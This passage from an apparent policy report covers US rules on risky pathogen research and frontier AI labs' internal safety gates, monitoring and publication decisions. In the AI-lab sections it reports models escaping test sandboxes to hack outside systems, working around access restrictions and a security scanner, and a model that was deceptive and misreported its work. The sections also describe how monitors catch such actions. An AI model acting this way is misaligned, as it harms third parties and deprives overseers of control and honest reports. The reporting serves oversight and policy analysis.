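An agency could punish violations by cutting off the project's funding and refusing future money for other life science research at the same institution, which gave universities a strong reason to watch all their laboratories. Agencies could also require universities that received federal money to review privately funded work. Institutions without federal money for life sciences were only encouraged to do something similar.

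The 2024 policy also defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes possible but highly unlikely outcomes. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long criticized the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus. He was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information. Like the Chinese and Zurich procedures, the policy relied on researchers to flag their own work.

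### The funding ban and the rules in late 2026

Universities never found out how well this procedure would work, because President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) blamed the previous administration for allowing "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, without enough oversight. The order directed agencies to stop funding this research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

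NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 procedure, according to its *Implementation Update*. In June 2025 it said it would end support for dangerous biological research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. The replacement policy came out in July 2026, nearly eleven months late.

In the meantime, the agencies had paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a report in the Chinese science magazine 科技导报. Critics found this odd because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The 2024 procedure had explicitly left the tuberculosis bacterium off the Category 1 list. A list can miss new dangers, but researchers and officials can also use it to see which pathogens don't need extra oversight.

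The United States Government (2026) has now dropped the list. Its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* applies to any biological agent and bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". If it is unclear whether a project fits this definition, the project can receive funding after a single national review body has examined it. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work is in scope, and their institutions must certify the declaration. If a funded project may have involved banned work, the researcher must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

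A footnote softens the ban by telling readers to weigh the harm against a project's contribution to medical countermeasures. Under the 2024 procedure, the funder compared risks and benefits at the end. Now the definition of forbidden research includes part of that comparison, so researchers have to make it themselves before they apply, and they face a penalty if they get it wrong. Lipsitch thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the aim is to discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, as he told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

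Cautious institutions will probably drop some work that nobody meant to ban.

The new random audits are a clear improvement. Each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is *not* in scope. Suppose ten researchers wrongly declare their work harmless. If the body audits the full quarter and recognizes every mistake, it has about a 94% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Each researcher still has a three-in-four chance of going undetected, but the government would at last have some idea of how many cases it is missing.

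The 2026 policy has formally replaced all the earlier ones. But according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the review body exists and agencies publish their guidance. The body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. As of early December, NIH does not appear to have announced either. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. Separate regulations on possessing and exporting the most dangerous agents remain in force. The government would need a new law to stop private laboratories from doing the banned research with their own money.

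### How AI differs

| | Dangerous biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers can list | Agents and kinds of experiment | Worrying capabilities, but not everything that might produce them |
| When the danger shows | Often in the proposal | Often after training |
| Who pays | To a large extent, governments | Mostly companies |
| What has to be contained | Organisms in laboratories | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and access to them |
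| What a thief gets | A sample or instructions, which still take skill to use | A working copy |
| Main US sanction | Loss of federal grants | No equivalent for a company without grants |

Biology's list of outcomes should carry over to AI better than its list of agents. An AI laboratory could list the capabilities that trigger a review, such as helping a novice make a weapon or breaking into well-defended computers without human help. But while a biologist can usually say which experiment might make a virus more transmissible, a general-purpose model may acquire a dangerous skill because its developers made it better at programming or chemistry. Reviewers may find that nearly all of the largest training runs could produce a listed capability, but those runs would at least be easy to identify, and few organizations can afford them.

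Those runs also need big data centres, which are about as hard to hide as a high-containment laboratory. After training, the resemblance ends. Under the 2024 procedure, institutions were to keep track of the organisms that reviewed projects produced and destroy them once they were no longer needed. A developer can track and destroy weights that have never left its servers, but not weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A description of a pathogen is also easy to copy, but someone still has to make the organism from it.

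That physical step gives governments another chance to intervene. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands. Screening orders would help even if the buyer got the design from a model nobody had reviewed. An AI system can attack computer networks without a comparable delivery of physical materials.

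The rule about stopping when results are unexpected seems the most useful part to borrow. It can work even when no one can foresee what a model will do, as long as people agree beforehand which test results will halt the work and who can restart it. Random audits and the question about safer methods would also transfer well. For instance, a team that wants to study how a model deceives people could often use a small model with no internet access. The review schedule would transfer badly because a mitigation plan and a funding decision could together take six months, by which time the model in the proposal may be obsolete.

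### Proposals to treat AI research as dual-use

In 2024, Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed applying the life sciences' dual-use framework, with redefined criteria, to research on large language models. In 2025, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues made a narrower proposal for AI models trained on biological data. They would use biologists' experience of dual-use research to decide which capabilities matter most, and have developers test for those before release. This looks more workable, because biologists have argued for years about which outcomes could start a pandemic.

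The US government has moved in the other direction. In 2024 it encouraged, but did not require, institutions to review computer models that could directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin, whoever paid for the work. The 2026 ban exempts purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a country or organization of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The science office will also convene agencies to monitor AI in biology.

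There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and most software for designing proteins or predicting mutations has nothing to do with weapons. A broad rule could have the same chilling effect on computational biology that Gronvall fears for infectious disease research. Universities would also struggle to find enough reviewers who understand both fields.

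But the exemption relies on someone reviewing the laboratory work later. An honest researcher with a federal grant will go through that review, but if a team publishes its design tool, a stranger can use it without submitting a proposal. Stanford's chemical toxicity project would probably fall outside both versions, since the 2024 guidance concerned biological agents and toxins and the 2026 rules leave out purely computational work.

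A university could avoid most of the overload by reviewing only tools with capabilities on a short list, and only when the team wants to share them. These reviews would do little about frontier models, which mostly come from companies that can pay for their own research and have no federal grant to lose.

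## Internal approval of risky work in AI companies

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, set most of the checks on their own research. A check at release, when outsiders can start to misuse a model, comes too late to prevent harm during testing. In 2026, models broke into other organizations' computers while their developers were still testing them. In the best-known case, the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI never planned to release.

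### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on computers it believed it had cut off from the internet. It had also meant to keep the agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) apart from one another, but they left each other files on an internal service that supplies software packages. They used the same service to reach the internet and break into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident on 5 July, a day after the service had become unstable and failed. The details come from OpenAI's report, which 日本時事新聞 summarizes in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

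The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states complained to OpenAI that it had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was isolated. The criticism seems fair, since it would have been reasonable to demand evidence of isolation before the test began.

In a similar case at Anthropic, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during four hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a break-in from January, which it didn't discover until August. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

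Government tests can also go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

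OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling research more tightly than public use. Models in training have not finished their safety training or passed the reviews for release. Researchers sometimes run far larger setups than any customer does, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI put to work on a famous fluid flow problem. And during training, models take enormous numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. AISI also warns, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge during development itself.

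### Accidents in ordinary tests

Hacking tests are obviously risky, but Claude has also caused trouble during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

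Claude's tasks included web searches, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data, according to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic calls most of the unintended behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task within the rules, it worked around them instead of stopping. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate.

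Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated clearly what Claude was allowed to do. It also admits that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so better instructions in the laboratory would solve only part of the problem. Testing offline protects strangers, but testers cannot see how the model would treat a real website. Some of the risk therefore moves to the next stage, when staff start using the model with a live connection.

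### What each gate requires

OpenAI described its approval gates on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into the stages of research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Testing has its own row in the table below because testers often remove safeguards on purpose.

| Gate | Evidence OpenAI wants | What stops the work |
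|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing training | Isolation that has survived attempts to break it; working monitors; ideally a written safety case | An automatic pause if a model reaches the internet; staff who cannot dismiss a serious alert |
| Testing | Strong isolation for any test that runs code written by a model; monitoring of tests with tools | The same controls as in training |
| Internal deployment (use by staff) | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how well monitors can detect bad behaviour | An automatic reviewer that sends risky coding actions back to the user; withdrawal of the model |
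| Release | More safety tests, a review of alerts from staff use, outside testing of the most capable models | A refusal to release; later, investigations of suspicious users |

Management makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The leaders, who are also responsible for revenue, can therefore overrule their safety advisers. By contrast, a Chinese company's ethics committee can itself reject a project.

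The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's written policy linking a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI first rated a model "Critical" in September 2026, for hacking. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, the model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

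The July break-in had happened two months earlier. The model responsible had no Critical rating, so the framework's rule about safeguards during development did not cover it. If a company waits for a rating before tightening security, it may learn how capable a model is only after the model has caused damage.

### Containing a model during training

OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm during research, because it does not think it can rely on alignment yet. A restricted environment limits what each model can touch, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of this isolation.

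Several barriers are much better than one, provided they fail independently. If each of two barriers fails once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. But in July a single service gave the agents both a way to communicate and a route to the internet. OpenAI now says it designs its controls so that compromising one service is not enough to gain internet access. Using models to test the barriers is sensible because they can try more attacks than people ever could. But passing these tests is weak evidence that the barriers are secure if the models miss the same flaws the engineers missed, or if a misaligned model finds a way out and does not report it.

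Companies also need monitoring to catch problems that internal approval misses. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test that used tools. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. This system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

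Written reasoning makes models easier to monitor, but research by Anthropic and others has found that it does not always reflect a model's actual goals, as Fortune (2026) noted in its coverage of the new procedures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

An incident on 20 September tested the new system. During a training exercise that involved searching for information, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured domain name system, the service that matches internet names to addresses. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. If the alert was of the highest priority, staff took about five times as long as the August procedure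 allowed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and it added blocks at two independent layers.

OpenAI has also built a central off switch, described in its *Control Room*, that covers every research job that runs a model and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function. If the Control Room itself fails, frontier models' output also stops. This is a good design, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene. The automatic pause for internet contact removes the wait for that decision for one kind of alert, but people still have to judge the others.

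### Written safety cases

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" but says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

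Even an imperfect safety case could be useful because it makes people write down their assumptions. If the July case had relied on the claim that the agents could not reach the internet, a reviewer could have asked for a list of every service the agents could use, which would have included the package service.

The team that wants to start a run also writes the argument for starting it. This is dangerous because researchers can overlook risks in their own projects, as Stanford's review showed. Someone outside the project should try to refute the argument before anybody approves the run.

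### Letting staff use a model

A model deployed internally stays inside the company but gains access to the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the source code and the company's infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. A model that tried to copy confidential data or weaken the tools that monitor it would have more opportunities there than in a customer's chat window.

Before this step, OpenAI tests whether a model evades restrictions and replays past coding sessions to see how the model would have behaved. It also installs the same filters it uses for the public, which guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

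These tests do not catch everything. In July OpenAI described a model that had bypassed a security scanner during a long task for staff. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI suspended the internal deployment, turned such incidents into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

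A company's approval for staff to use a model should be easy to withdraw. Withdrawing it may become harder as employees come to depend on the model for their daily work, including building safeguards.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal approval means little if every model passes. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorization and at accurately reporting what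 it had done.

This is the best evidence so far that a company's internal approval process can stop a launch. The launch was weeks away, the model was commercially valuable, and OpenAI gave specific reasons. But it was a fairly easy case. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a product, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers also dislike an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so safety and commercial interests largely favored the same decision. A harder test would be a model that pleases customers but poses a small risk of disaster to everyone else.

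The decision also covered only release. A deceptive model may be more dangerous when used inside the company, where it can reach the source code, so the same test results ought to be considered earlier, when the company decides whether to allow internal use.

Several academics welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but did not want to depend on the company's goodwill. Fazl Barez of Oxford told the Science Media Centre, in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that outsiders need a way to find out how OpenAI reached the decision. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem. This matters for any approval test that a company can retake. If a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing by luck and the developer submits five slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is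 about 67%.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development and the world may be less safe. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months under the policy.

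The critics' case is partly about trust. In November the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cite the February decision. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive. If a company can withdraw the promise at that point, employees and governments cannot rely on it.

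Anthropic's argument is reasonable for dangers that come from competition (Bostrom's Type-2a), because a rival can do the work that Anthropic stops. It is much weaker for accidents. A laboratory that stops work on a model it cannot contain prevents its own accident, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to wait for its rivals and still promised to stop any work it could not contain.

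OpenAI's pauses suggest that a company can stop some work briefly and remain a leading developer. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It also delayed many other jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays", but it kept its position. Its experience doesn't show that a company could do the same with a year-long pause.

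The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies more on reviews triggered by particular events. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. It extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. This is narrower than OpenAI's new practice of reviewing every frontier model before staff use it. Anthropic reports on a regular schedule, so its reports can cover a model that never reaches a release review. But the break-in at Hugging Face took days, so a three-month wait for a report could be too long. A company would do best to review each risky step beforehand and report regularly on everything it runs.

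### Commercial pressure

OpenAI, much like Anthropic, argues that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. In a post summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it proposes that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing agreed thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already discussed a joint voluntary pause with staff in September, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers.

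Competition can also favour caution, because companies compete for researchers as well as customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes pressure from worried staff around the time of the August pause. A company that loses its best safety researchers will struggle to run any of these approval gates.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic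 is right about internal use, given what models did in tests this year. If a company cancels the release of a dangerous model but keeps using it to build its successors, the public loses the product and still bears some of the risk.

### Outside checks on the companies

A company that writes its own framework can also interpret it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new*, 2026). Whoever is right, a safety requirement should be clear enough to prevent this argument after release.

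OpenAI has started to let outsiders inspect its work more closely. After the July break-in, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. In November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on site. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and the publication of results. This is more promising than sending a finished model to an outside tester, because assessors inside the company can check whether staff follow the procedures. For example, they could pick alerts at random and measure how long people took to respond. But they cannot refuse a training run, so their influence depends on what they may publish and whether management listens.

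California is suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, and wants a court to order safeguards. News of the suit appeared on the same day as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). California's existing law had not required OpenAI to report the July break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

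### Employees who report problems

Outsiders usually learn about a failure only if someone inside tells them. Any OpenAI employee can now propose an incident for public disclosure, even if it caused no harm, and the company says it also looks for such incidents itself. If people disagree about publishing, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This channel is useful for ordinary incidents but less suitable for a complaint that senior managers ignored the group's advice, because the group consists of company leaders.

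Staff also need protection when they speak outside the company. In 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. In August 2026 state attorneys general asked the company to protect employees from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also asked it to stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in until it could show the tests were safe.

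A company could make reporting safer by letting employees take concerns to non-executive board members and speak to the embedded assessors without a manager present. It would also need to say in advance which technical details employees may share, since a thorough account of how a model escaped could help someone else's model do the same.

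## Deciding what to publish

Many AI findings, such as an account of how a model escaped, can help both defenders and attackers. Publication is usually the last point at which anyone can limit who gets them, because nobody can take a paper back from the people who have read it.

### What a laboratory can hold back

A laboratory can publish part of a finding and withhold the rest. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that different parts help different people. The people who gain most have the skill to use what they read but could not have discovered it themselves.

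| Part of the finding | Who gains most from it | How long secrecy is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that something is possible | Rivals unsure whether to try | Briefly, because even an unexplained silence is a hint |
| The method | Skilled researchers who hadn't had the idea | Until a leak or a rediscovery |
| The code | People who couldn't write it from the paper | A little longer than the method |
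| The model weights | People who can't afford to train the model | Until training gets cheap or someone steals them |
| An easy-to-use tool | Almost anyone | Until someone builds another |

AI researchers have no single agreed procedure for deciding what to release. The habits of software security and the advice in the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from a non-profit that brings companies and academics together, suggest something like this:

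1. The researchers describe the finding to a reviewer outside their team before they submit a paper, post it online or give a talk.
2. The reviewer asks who could use each part, what harm they could do and whether anyone can fix the weakness.
3. A committee decides, part by part, whether to publish, cut details, delay, share with vetted people only or withhold.
4. If a fix is possible, the people who can make it hear first and get a deadline.
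5. The committee sets a date to reconsider anything it has withheld.

Researchers and companies both have an interest in whether work is published. Researchers need publications to get jobs, and companies want to protect trade secrets. Journals often see the work too late, after much of the field has read it online. A committee that decides what to publish should therefore include someone who gains nothing either way.

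How long to delay publication depends on what people will do in the meantime. Critics of OpenAI's caution in 2019 pointed out that researchers who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing, but the vendor spends that month writing a patch. If nobody is working on a defence, a month's delay achieves very little. Whom to tell first also depends on who can act. OpenAI and Anthropic took the cryptographic flaws that their unreleased models found in 2026 to the US government, according to 字母榜's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026).

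### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication gives more help to people who would misuse it or to people who would stop them. Attackers benefit only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. The same is true of defenders, but they also need an effective defence that is cheap enough for people to adopt.

Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because programmers can often write a patch in weeks and computers install it automatically. Publishing a flaw in a lock helps them much less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders least, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear weapon.

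They consider much of AI closer to locks than to software, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software patch can't fix.

Attackers can train AI models to evade software that detects fakes. The team that built Grover, a model for generating and detecting fake news, removed the articles its detector caught and found the remaining ones harder to detect. Checking every phone call for synthetic voices would require surveillance and would flag genuine conversations. Large platforms such as Facebook employ enough AI researchers to discover many of the relevant ideas themselves, so publication may add little to their defences. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.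 They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and public scrutiny, which could still justify publication.

This argument works well for impersonation, but AI models that hack computers complicate it. A flaw found by such a model is an ordinary software flaw, and publishing it after the patch usually helps defenders. Publishing the method for building the model is riskier, because a patch fixes only one flaw and anyone with the method can build a model that finds others. Defenders can use the method too, but they have to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. A reviewer should therefore decide separately whether to publish the flaw and whether to publish the method.

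Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They would exclude the common argument that a paper does no harm because another group will publish the same thing soon. If every group relied on that argument, they would all publish, including the groups that thought publishing was a mistake.

### Ten laboratories with the same finding

The unilateralist's curse arises even when everyone means well. Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With N laboratories and an error rate of p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

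*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses a simple model to show how often laboratories would publish by mistake. Each laboratory estimates the value to the world of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, a single laboratory publishes about 16% of the time. With four laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%. None of them is reckless, and their average estimate may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone. Auctions have the same problem, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the object is worth.

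In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium fission could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. Others may well have done the same. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

The simplest remedy is a vote. If six of the ten laboratories must agree before anyone publishes, the chance of releasing the harmful finding falls from 65% to about 0.015%. Even letting one laboratory chosen at random decide for all ten would cut the chance to 10%. Laboratories that can't communicate can each demand a larger apparent benefit before publishing. In one version of the model, the best threshold for four laboratories is one standard deviation above zero.

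The figure of 0.015% is far too low to expect in practice, because it assumes that the laboratories make unrelated mistakes, but they hire from the same universities and use similar tests. Suppose that in 5% of cases a flaw in a shared test fools all ten at once, and that otherwise they err independently, at a rate that keeps each laboratory's total error at 10%.

| How the laboratories err | At least one would publish | Six of ten would agree |
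|---|---|---|
| Independently | 65% | 0.015% |
| About half of each one's errors are shared | 45% | 5% |
| All errors are shared | 10% | 10% |

If half the errors are shared, the vote still cuts the risk by a factor of nine, but it fails over 300 times as often as it would with independent errors. Adding laboratories that rely on the same test would hardly help. Adding a reviewer who uses a different method would reduce the risk more.

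Voting can also block findings that should be published. If ten laboratories vote, six must approve, and each recognizes a good finding 90% of the time, the finding will almost always pass. But if nervous lawyers make each laboratory approve only half the good findings, a good finding will pass just 38% of the time. Giving every laboratory a veto is much worse than voting at the same error rate. If each has a 10% chance of objecting wrongly, at least one will block a good finding 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

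A vote among laboratories also has practical problems. The voters need to know what they are voting on, so they face Szilard's dilemma of having to spread a secret to protect it. Laboratories that avoided a line of research because they thought it dangerous won't have the finding, so a vote among those that do will lean towards optimism. And a laboratory that intends to ignore the outcome can still vote.

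Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, is a harder case for the principle. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include the public, who were affected by the secrecy, and that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post written in response, notes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else. That is a good reason to apply the principle only to findings that would help someone cause serious physical harm. It would then not apply to an employee who reveals that a company ignored its own safety tests, since that doesn't help anyone cause such harm.

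### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews, so it released the weights of only a small version. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

Two master's students at Brown University had by then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized the delay because he said such models weren't dangerous. When his own team later released a model, he said such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

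OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show whether the delay was useful, because the model might have been harmless from the start. The students showed that withholding weights protects little when the method is public and training is cheap. But Shevlane and Dafoe rightly add that many people who might misuse a model have less skill and computing power than a state or a pair of students at a good university.

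Staged release has since become common, but in a different form. GPT-2 ended up as a free download. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and let customers use the model through its servers, where it could watch for abuse and cut people off. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and gave it only to a limited group. Keeping the weights is safer than the 2019 approach because the company can reverse a release, at least while the weights stay secure, but it doesn't address the risk from developers who publish theirs.

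### What conferences ask of authors

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of these statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and varied in how specific and certain they were. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. Neither study could show whether writing a statement made anyone change a project or withhold a result.

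NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year and replaced it with a checklist. The Partnership on AI welcomed the checklist in its 2021 recommendations, but also wanted authors to discuss the particular capability their paper adds, at a length that matches its importance, and to report how much computing they used. A reviewer can use the computing figure to estimate how expensive it would be for an attacker to copy the work.

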